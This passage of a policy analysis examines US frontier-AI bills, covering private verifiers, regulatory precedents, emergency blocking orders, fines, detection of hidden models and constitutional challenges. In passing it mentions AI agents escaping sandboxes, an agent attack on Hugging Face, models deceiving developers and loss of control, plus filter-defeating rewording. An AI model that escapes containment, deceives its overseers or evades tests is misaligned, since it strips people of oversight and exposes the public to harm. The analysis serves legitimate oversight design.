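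Private firms are also at a disadvantage when testing involves classified information. The July bill lets an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result, but it doesn't give IVOs access to such information. An IVO assessing the nuclear weapons information a model can provide would still need help from the Energy Department's laboratories.

### Workplace equipment, radios and military suppliers

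Since 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised private laboratories that certify electrical equipment and other products for use in American workplaces. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. OSHA examines each laboratory's competence and independence, visits its sites, and audits it after recognising it, but doesn't test the products itself. The laboratories must also inspect the factories to make sure that the goods made there match the sample they tested.

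In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that people who used the scheme generally thought its design was sound. Their main complaint was that OSHA's small staff took too long to decide laboratories' applications. A similar backlog at a Commerce office could hold up the whole FRONTIER scheme, because the developers' duty to hire an IVO depends on the first licence being issued.

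OSHA's laboratories have a big advantage over an AI verifier because they test against detailed published standards. Two laboratories that measure the insulation on the same power tool should get nearly the same result, so a manufacturer gains little by looking for a lenient laboratory. Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act leaves far more to the assessor's judgement.

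The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has gone further and lets private certification bodies issue the approvals that phones, routers and other radio devices need before sale. These bodies rely on measurements by accredited test laboratories. Manufacturers choose and pay both the certification bodies and the laboratories. The FCC gives guidance on unfamiliar technology and can set aside a certificate. The certification bodies must also retest a sample of at least 5% of the products they approve.

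The scheme made it possible to approve huge numbers of devices, but the FCC was slow to check who owned the laboratories. It stopped authorising new equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 2022 on national-security grounds, yet a Huawei test laboratory kept its recognition until 2024. In May 2025 the FCC voted to bar laboratories and certification bodies that certain foreign adversaries own or control. The FCC estimated that laboratories in China were then testing about three-quarters of the electronics bound for the United States. The FRONTIER Act requires IVOs to report their funding sources and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders, which should reveal problems like this earlier if Commerce reads the reports.

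The Pentagon turned to outside assessors because letting suppliers certify their own cybersecurity had failed. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently putting the required protections in place. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, many suppliers with sensitive information must now hire an authorised assessor every three years. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, which may not judge a company that it recently advised on the same requirements. The Pentagon's own specialists assess the assessors' security and carry out the assessments for the most sensitive contracts.

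The shortage of assessors has been severe. The Pentagon estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment, but fewer than a hundred firms were authorised to carry out assessments when it began putting the requirement into contracts in November 2025. Earlier that year, the inspector general had found that the authorisation process did not reliably establish that assessors met the programme's requirements. Pressure to relieve the shortage makes this vetting problem harder to fix.

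AI verifiers would have far fewer clients, since probably fewer than ten companies would cross the FRONTIER Act's highest thresholds. But each assessment would be much harder, and no public checklist for it exists, whereas the Pentagon's assessors worked from a written list of 110 security requirements.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its work to employees of the companies it regulates. Congress allowed this because the agency could never employ enough specialists to check every component of an airliner, and manufacturers already employ them. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005, Boeing chose which of its own engineers would make findings on the agency's behalf, and it paid and managed them.

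The FAA can keep any part of a certification for itself, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who could act for the agency.

The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing originally designed it to move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but during development raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at lower speeds. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the plane's angle.

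The inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA explaining the change, and that key FAA engineers did not know how powerful the software had become, so they had judged it a minor addition to a familiar system. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

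The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report blamed Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight. It cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who did delegated work said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

An IVO would be more independent than those engineers because it would be a separate company with a federal licence, and its staff would not depend on the developer for promotion. The FRONTIER Act would not allow Heron's developer to appoint its own employees as verifiers, so part of the Boeing case doesn't apply.

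The FAA's lack of information is the more worrying precedent. It chose which work to keep based on Boeing's description of the aircraft, which was out of date. An IVO would face the same problem if Heron's developer tested a model that could only answer questions, then gave it tools for ordering laboratory supplies. The bill's access rights help only if the IVO knows to ask. Requiring the developer to tell the IVO about every significant change before making it would be a stronger protection. The July bill's rules on substantial modifications come closest to this. They require the developer to publish a report by the day it deploys the change, but don't separately require it to warn the IVO in advance.

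After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, required the agency to approve the individuals who do delegated work, and banned interference with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. The FRONTIER Act offers less protection to assessors and engineers under pressure. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Any member of the public could report a critical safety incident to Commerce in confidence, but a boss softening an assessor's report would not count as one.

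### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The evidence from these schemes comes from failures, so it can't show how much different rules would have helped. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured this for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the price and paid directly. The four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system with these rules:

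- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly for the factories in the new one. They evidently knew how to take an accurate reading, so incompetence can't explain the difference.

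The factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator knew how much they actually polluted. Gujarat later adopted random assignment of auditors as state policy.

The experiment tested the rules as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat checks. Smoke is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. An engineer who returns to the same chimney and gets triple the auditor's reading has reason to suspect the auditor, but two verifiers may honestly disagree about whether Heron's benefits outweigh its risks.

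The July FRONTIER Act contains only a weak version of each rule:

| Rule | Gujarat experiment | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | Random assignment | The developer, from the licensed firms |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce has yet to write |
| Repeat checks | A random 20% | Whenever Commerce chooses to order one |
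| Reward for accuracy | Higher pay in the second year | Loss of the licence if verified models prove badly protected |

The bill has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for compliance auditors than for IVOs. It forbids a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids any payment that depends on the result. It leaves such conflicts to regulation for IVOs, although their judgements matter more. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute welcomed the bill but asked for clearer auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

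Commerce might be able to adopt some of Gujarat's rules without a new law. Its power to write conflict-of-interest rules could plausibly let it fix fees, and perhaps require payment through a central account. Random assignment would be harder to defend in court, because the bill requires the developer to "retain" an IVO, which normally implies a choice. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

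Repeat checks need no change, and they would cost little in so small a market. If eight developers each received two reports a year, rechecking a random 20% would add about three assessments annually. An IVO that softened every report on one client would face a 59% chance of at least one recheck within two years, since the probability that none of its four reports is rechecked is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The second team should focus on facts that two honest assessors would agree on, such as whether the first team ran the tests it listed and how often Heron's filters fail against a fixed set of attacks. CAISI could do the rechecks under the developers' voluntary agreements, or Commerce could order a second IVO to do them.

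### Too few firms and too few clients

The most immediate objection to IVOs is that hardly any firms could do the job. Hadfield says the strongest independent work comes from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and calls them small. METR's investigation of a single incident at OpenAI took three people six days. Continuous assessment of even one large developer would take far more people.

Supporters can reply that demand will create supply, and that a new firm could obtain the skills it lacks by subcontracting. The bill would also require GAO to report every year on the market for IVOs, including how many hold licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering, and how independent the IVOs are of the industry. GAO would also recommend ways to protect that independence.

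Its first report is due a year after enactment, probably six months or more before any developer has to hire an IVO, so it would come too early to contain much. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the office responsible for the rules exists only through a single line in the bill's definitions. Developers are due to hire external auditors by December 31 under the White House accord, so firms may be competing for the same few specialists before Congress passes anything.

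The shortage of clients is a less obvious problem and will last longer. An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can afford to lose a difficult one. An IVO with two clients might lose half its income if it gave one of them a bad report, because that client could switch to another licensed firm. The July bill doesn't require the developer to explain such a change. American stock-market rules partly address this problem for financial auditors by requiring a listed company to announce within four business days that it has changed auditors and to disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. Commerce could copy that rule, or license IVOs on condition that they serve each client for a fixed term.

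### Shopping for a lenient verifier

King believes competition will improve the quality of verification, because IVOs will build track records and "no AI developer wants to work with" one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but developers also don't want an IVO that recommends retraining a finished model. A fast, cheap and lenient firm would satisfy all these preferences. Under the old system in Gujarat, the auditors who kept their clients happy were those whose readings fell just below the limit.

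King would reply that Commerce can revoke the licence of a firm that does biased or shoddy work. That threat deters firms only if Commerce can find out that the work was bad. With pollution, an inspector can check within days. But the disasters that IVOs are supposed to prevent are rare, so a lenient firm could approve weak safeguards for a decade before one occurred and have an excellent reputation until then. Fathom wants verifiers to answer for "real-world outcomes", but an absence of catastrophes is almost no evidence of which verifiers are careful.

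Commerce could get better evidence by recording smaller failures, such as jailbreaks that outsiders find in models an IVO has recently approved, and by comparing IVOs on the same model. It could also set a stricter floor. The bill directs the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for assessments, and these could specify a minimum computing budget, a test with the safeguards off and a set of attacks that every IVO must try. More detailed requirements would remove some of the variety in methods that makes private verification attractive. The June draft went further towards a common standard. As Hadfield describes it, CAISI would have set the acceptable level of risk together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts.

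## Blocking a release, fining a developer and finding violations

The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides a strong response if the developer keeps selling Heron after the verifier reports that the model will still help with a biological weapon when a request is simply reworded. The response is weak if the developer refuses to let the verifier in, which would leave nobody outside the company knowing what Heron can do.

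### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Under section 8 of the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as sales. It could also be narrower, for example letting vetted drug companies keep using Heron while cutting off the public, or allowing sales only while a stronger filter is running. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who is in charge of the technical rules, but can overrule the advice.

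In the bill, "imminent" means that a foreseeable and material risk is "present or impending". Most readers would take this to mean that a disaster is close, but Commerce's lawyers could argue that only the risk has to exist today, even if the disaster might be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could block Heron as soon as its filters failed. The developer would reply that "imminent" must require more than the existence of a risk, and a judge might well agree.

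The Secretary has to begin with a provisional order, which Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains can rest on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary finds in writing that there isn't time. The order takes effect when Commerce serves it on the company, and these deadlines follow:

| Day | What happens |
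|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

If a hearing takes the full 30 days, the Secretary could have only five more days to issue a final order with written reasons. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts. Each renewal of a final order lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The order must also state the conditions that would end it. If the developer asks the Secretary to lift it, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

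At the hearing, the Secretary has to show "adequate evidence" for the order and give the developer the information behind it, but the Secretary can choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final order follows. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the developer could lose 45 days of sales and never get an ordinary court review. The public might not hear about it, because the Secretary only has to publish final orders. Congressional committees would get a copy of the provisional order within three days.

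Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods that the Secretary has published. If there are none, the requirement does not apply, so a Secretary who wants full discretion has a reason not to publish any.

The developer couldn't escape the order by renaming Heron. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers versions made by retraining, compressing or merging the model, and later models that learn substantially from its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act in concert with them. A rival that had independently trained a model on Heron's answers wouldn't be bound, so Commerce would need a separate order against it.

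These powers help much less when a developer refuses testing, because the Secretary needs evidence of danger and the developer is withholding it. The July bill doesn't make refusal a ground for blocking a model, so the government would have to ask a court for a fine and an order to admit the verifier. Trahan's revised version also lets the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, though its time limits and penalties may differ.

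### Stronger and weaker blocking powers

Under the MONITOR Act, Heron's developer would gain nothing by refusing a test, because it couldn't release the model without approval. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, S.2938, has the same effect, since it bars anyone who hasn't complied with the Energy Department's programme from deploying a model.

SAFE would let the Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, even if no disaster is imminent. The rewording that defeats Heron's filters would probably be enough to justify a block. The Secretary would have more discretion than under FRONTIER, and the developer would have more reason to ask how Commerce defines "unacceptable".

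If Heron could help someone make a nerve agent, the Secretary could use the FRONTIER power to stop its release. Anthropic's leaked draft would give the government no power to do so, because its shorter list of harms leaves out chemical weapons.

Other proposals would require a test without letting the tester block a release. OpenAI's framework would make CAISI evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI couldn't block a model and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a bill that would give the NSA 21 days to test a model. The release wouldn't depend on the test, and the bill has no process for resolving disagreements over the results. Such a test could still be useful if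 another official had the power to act on a bad result.

In September, Senate negotiators discussed a different arrangement that would involve federal courts when the government wanted to block a release. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reported that companies could challenge the decision in court, and that the senators hadn't settled how much power the government would have. If the government had to persuade a judge before blocking a release, developers would have more protection against a political decision. But the government would have to explain a new danger to a generalist judge within days, possibly using classified evidence.

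*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. President Trump had meanwhile said that existing authorities gave the government adequate tools.

Congress would also need to keep two blocking powers from conflicting. The July FRONTIER Act overrides any other law that doesn't expressly refer to section 8, so that its emergency order remains the only federal power of its kind. But the kill-switch bill would let Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports. If Congress passed both without a cross-reference, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security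 shutdown order was unenforceable.

### Who can sue

Commerce can't fine anyone under the July FRONTIER Act. Fines require a civil case, which the US Attorney General can bring. For most violations, a state attorney general who has opted in to the scheme can also bring one.

| Violation | Maximum civil penalty | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or report an incident | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating states |
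| Failing to hire a verifier or give it access | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General and participating states |
| Failing to register | $10,000 per day | US Attorney General and participating states |
| Defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US Attorney General only |

For the first two kinds of violation, a court can also order the developer to comply. Such an order matters more than the fine if the government's main aim is to get a verifier on site. Verifiers can only refer violations to the federal and state attorneys general.

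This division protects developers from an agency that writes the rules, brings the charge and sets the fine. But Commerce's experts must persuade Justice Department lawyers, who may have more urgent cases, to take theirs. A participating state could sue if the Justice Department didn't, but the Attorney General can take over by suing for the same violations, which stops the state's case. The state's case resumes only if a court dismisses the federal claim without a binding resolution on the merits. An Attorney General who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue it and settle cheaply, and the settlement might end the state's case as well.

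States cannot enforce an emergency order. If the Secretary issued one and the Attorney General declined to defend it, the developer could ignore it with little immediate risk. A later administration might still prosecute, since wilfully violating an order is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

### What the fines would cost

A developer at the July bill's revenue threshold for needing a verifier, $5 billion over 36 months, takes in about $4.6 million a day:

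$5 billion ÷ 1,095 days ≈ $4.6 million

The maximum fine for refusing a verifier is $1 million a day for a single violation, which is 22% of the company's revenue. That would hurt the company, but a larger one would barely notice. For example, a developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year makes $100 million a day, so the same fine would cost it 1% of its revenue.

Developers also have to consider the chance that the government discovers a violation, sues and wins. Multiplying that chance by the daily fine gives the expected fine for each day of violation.

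| Chance of paying | Expected fine per day | Share of revenue at $4.6 million a day | Share of revenue at $100 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 22% | 1% |
| 50% | $500,000 | 11% | 0.5% |
| 25% | $250,000 | 5.5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | $100,000 | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Suppose Heron would bring in a tenth of its developer's revenue, and that admitting the verifier would delay the launch. Each day of delay would cost the smaller company about $460,000 in sales, so it would lose money by refusing if it were sure to pay a fine of $1 million a day. Refusing would become profitable if the chance of paying fell below 46%. The larger company would lose $10 million for each day of delay, so it would gain by refusing even if it were sure to pay the full fine. If its chance of paying were one in four, the fine would have to be $40 million a day to cancel out the gain.

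The calculation probably overstates the temptation. Running a model is expensive, so profits are smaller than revenue, and some customers would wait for Heron and buy it later. The government might also count several violations at once. If the developer had hired no verifier, published no safety framework and failed to report an incident, the maximum would be $3 million a day. But $1 million is the maximum per violation, and a judge could impose much less. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of beating a competitor to market, which could be worth far more than two months of sales.

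Congress could set larger penalties for larger companies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For the company with $36.5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $1.1 billion, which the FRONTIER Act's basic fine would take three years to reach. The U.S. Senate text of S.2938 instead sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day, so a court could impose more on a richer company.

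The emergency-order fine of $10 million a day is a stronger deterrent. It is more than twice the daily revenue of a developer at the threshold, though only a tenth of the larger company's. For executives at a company that size, the possibility of prison may matter more than the fine, because they would have to serve the sentence themselves.

The penalty for failing to register is the weakest. A developer that stayed off the register for a full year would owe $3.65 million. The lightest duty to register applies to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Even for a company that only just meets that threshold, the penalty would be about 1% of its average annual AI spending.

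### Finding an untested model

Commerce would know about a public launch of Heron, because nobody can secretly sell a chatbot to millions of people. The developer could more easily hide a model it used only internally, an important change to a model already on sale, or a training run that had crossed the computing threshold.

Registration under the July FRONTIER Act does little to reveal any of these, because developers don't have to list their models. The bill that King & Spalding describes would create a public register and require providers to list each model before introducing it into commerce. The Commerce Department could then compare the register with what is on sale, but a model that never leaves the company wouldn't appear in either place.

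The threshold of 10²⁶ operations gives the government a clearer rule but no way to check the figure. Large training runs do leave traces outside the company. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, a developer would need about 32,000 of them running for three months:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000

The companies that sold those chips or supply their electricity may have records that officials could compare with the developer's own figures. The Romney bill in the U.S. Senate (2024) would have extended federal oversight to advanced chips and rented computing, which could have given officials such a second source. The July FRONTIER Act places no reporting duty on chip sellers or cloud companies. Even if it did, a developer could spread a run across several providers, and it needs fewer chips if they are newer.

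Incident reports come from the developer too. The July bill gives the company 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Refusing a test isn't one of them. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so if an agent left its sandbox for ten minutes and engineers shut it down, some companies would report it and others wouldn't.

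The Institute for Security and Technology compares this problem with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

Employees are the most likely to know about a skipped test or a false compute figure. The September coalition letter published by ARI cites multiple whistleblower accounts as a reason for the Senate to act, and recommends whistleblower protections as a further measure. An engineer who reports a violation risks losing a very well-paid job, so protection from dismissal may not be enough. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases. If Congress copied that rule and a developer paid fines of $1 million a day for 60 days, the engineer could receive $6 million to $18 million. Rewards that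 large would attract weak or malicious claims, which Commerce would have to sort through.

Inspections would be the most direct way to find violations, but the July FRONTIER Act gives Commerce no general power to enter a company or subpoena its records. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment of a very large developer and ask to see the verifier's unredacted report and supporting files. Those files may not exist if the developer has refused to work with a verifier.

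The Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products. S.2938 would require developers to hand over a model's weights and code on request, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Either power would help find violations, but an inspector can only ask for a model that the government knows or suspects exists.

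### Internal use

If a model stays inside the company, no customers can complain about it and no competitors can study it. The coalition letter says companies haven't been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and calls for tests before internal deployment as well as public release.

The quarterly summaries of internal risks under the July FRONTIER Act could come too late for Heron. If the developer sent a summary just before finishing the model, it could use Heron internally and start selling it two months later, before the next summary was due.

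The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face persuaded at least one of the bill's cosponsors that the bill should do more. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. An inspector could check compliance with such rules before an incident. SAFE's evaluators would have the best chance of noticing a new internal model because they would work in the same building as its users, but they might still miss one that a small team kept on a separate cluster.

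### Foreign developers

The July FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a large enough model, which appears to include a Chinese company selling access to Americans. Enforcement against such a company would be difficult. A verifier would need to visit offices and read records in China, whose government might forbid it. An American court could fine the company, but the Attorney General could collect only from assets within reach of American courts, such as money owed by its American customers.

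An emergency order could do more. If an American cloud company hosted the foreign model and knew about the order, the government could argue that the company was acting in concert with the developer and had to stop. If that argument succeeded, American businesses would lose the easiest way to use the model. People could still use it through servers abroad, and export controls wouldn't prevent this because they restrict what leaves the United States.

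### Weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could switch Fable off in June because customers reached it through the company's own computers. If Heron's developer published the weights instead, thousands of people could have copies within a day. The Secretary could order the developer to take down its download page, but neither of them could delete the copies people had already downloaded.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, an order against Heron's developer would cover modified versions of the model, but it generally wouldn't bind a stranger who downloaded Heron and retrained it. To bind the stranger, Commerce would have to show that they were acting in concert with the company. Fines are also a poor deterrent here. A developer that gives its model away might earn very little from the release, and a fine imposed afterwards wouldn't undo the release.

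The government therefore has to act before the weights are public. S.2938 counts an open-source release as deployment, according to Legisletter, so the developer would have to join the testing programme first, but a bad result wouldn't stop the release. MONITOR's requirement for approval would let the government block it if the developer were within reach of American law. For an open-source release, evaluators should rely most on the test with safeguards off, because anyone who downloads Heron can remove its filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

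## How courts could limit a testing mandate

If Commerce stops the sale of Heron, the developer can ask a federal court to lift the order. If the government seeks a fine, the developer can raise the same objections in its defence. Some objections would be that Congress did not give the agency the power it used. These are much more dangerous for an agency relying on an old law than for one acting under a new statute that plainly describes the power. Other objections would be based on the Constitution, which also limits Congress.

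### Old laws and new ones

If Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act, without a new law from Congress, to bar anyone from releasing a frontier model until CAISI had tested it, the developer's lawyers would probably begin with the major questions doctrine. This doctrine requires an agency claiming power over a matter of great economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that a little-used section of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal to cleaner sources.

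The lawyers could point out that Commerce had never used export law this way before June 2026. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. In January the House passed a bill extending export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that the House did so because the controls had not traditionally covered software used over the internet. A judge might infer that existing law doesn't cover remote use.

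Commerce would reply that the Act explicitly covers emerging technologies, and that courts usually give the executive more room on national security. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible. But the Supreme Court weakened the national-security argument somewhat in February, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). It held, six to three, that an emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Reason (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes".

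In the tariffs ruling, only two justices joined Roberts in relying on the major questions doctrine. The other three in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes this split as sharp. A developer challenging a testing mandate therefore can't count on five votes for the doctrine, but it could also win by showing that the ordinary meaning of export law doesn't authorise compulsory testing.

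That second route became easier in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Until then, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Now they decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still find Commerce's expertise persuasive.

A new statute would remove most of this risk. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that requiring approval before release would need new legislation for this reason. If Congress explicitly authorized Commerce to require testing of frontier models and block their release, a major questions challenge would have little basis unless Commerce went beyond the statute's text.

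*Loper Bright* would still matter where the law's wording is unclear. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a judge would decide whether an "imminent" risk could include a disaster that might be years away. Congress could expressly let Commerce define such a term, and the court would then mainly check that Commerce had stayed within the limits Congress set.

### Handing power to Commerce and to private firms

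A developer could also argue that a statute gives the agency too much power. Congress can't give away its power to make law, so it has to provide an "intelligible principle" to guide an agency's decisions. The developer might say that SAFE breaks this rule by letting the Secretary block any model that seems unacceptably dangerous.

Courts have almost never accepted such arguments. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision, counts only two statutes that the Court has struck down on this ground, both in 1935. The challengers in that case objected to a telephone and internet subsidy that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) funds by charging telecoms companies. According to the blog Notice & Comment, they wanted the Court to abandon the lenient test, but six justices kept it. The FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion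 in damage give Commerce more guidance than many statutes that courts have upheld.

A court could still uphold a broad power but interpret it narrowly. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favours stricter limits on agencies, notes in *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* that Justice Elena Kagan cited *Loper Bright* while interpreting the FCC's powers in this way. Judges might similarly limit SAFE's power over the growth of models' capabilities to cases of catastrophic danger.

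The 2025 case also matters for private verifiers, because the FCC had a private company run the subsidy. According to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, the Court allowed this because the FCC kept the final say. The FRONTIER Act should pass the same test, since the Secretary, not the verifier, decides whether to issue an emergency order. MONITOR would be at greater risk if officials approved whatever a verifier recommended. Commerce would need enough staff to read the reports and sometimes disagree with them.

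### Is releasing a model speech?

Courts could find that a testing mandate violates the First Amendment, whether it rests on existing powers or a new statute. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained his speech, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which meant the panel's opinion no longer counted as precedent. The government later relaxed its rules.

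Two other appeals courts took a middle position. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges must also consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function rather than the ideas it expressed.

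EFF, the digital-rights group that brought Bernstein's case, argues that the principle "code is speech" also applies to export controls on language models. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. They acknowledge the serious objection that a language model's function is to produce language. They also expect courts to treat the text people produce with a model as those people's own protected speech.

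How a court treated the block on Heron might depend on Commerce's reason for it. If Commerce objected to Heron's answers about viruses, it would be objecting to their content, and courts are most suspicious of restrictions based on content. The block would be easier to defend if the danger was that Heron could order supplies and direct laboratory equipment. Blocking a hacking agent would be even easier to defend, because breaking into a network is an action, whatever words the model uses to do it.

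A rule requiring approval before release could also be challenged as a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, but they sometimes accept a licensing system with strong safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act by a short fixed deadline and to go to court and prove its case, and it required the court to decide quickly. Mark and Scher expect approval rules for AI to survive as a licensing system of this kind, even if a model counts as speech.

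MONITOR would be more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than FRONTIER, because it has a general approval requirement while FRONTIER restricts models only in emergencies. FRONTIER's 45-day provisional order would still be hard to defend under *Freedman*, because the government wouldn't have to go to court during that time. The July bill lets a developer bring constitutional claims immediately, so a First Amendment claim might be the developer's fastest way to reach a judge.

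The speech claim is probably strongest for a developer that publishes its weights, since that looks most like publishing a text. But blocking such a model after its release would be nearly useless. Congress could reduce the legal risk by setting short deadlines and requiring Commerce to defend each block before a judge.

A smaller problem is that rules requiring companies to publish information may violate the First Amendment. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A list of safety tests and results is more factual, and courts usually give governments more latitude to require factual information about a product. Requiring confidential reports to Commerce would be legally safer than requiring public statements of a company's views on catastrophic risk.

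### Inspections and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches also protects businesses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter the nonpublic areas of a business without the owner's consent. Such a warrant is easier to get than a criminal one, because the agency can rely on a neutral inspection plan instead of evidence of a violation.

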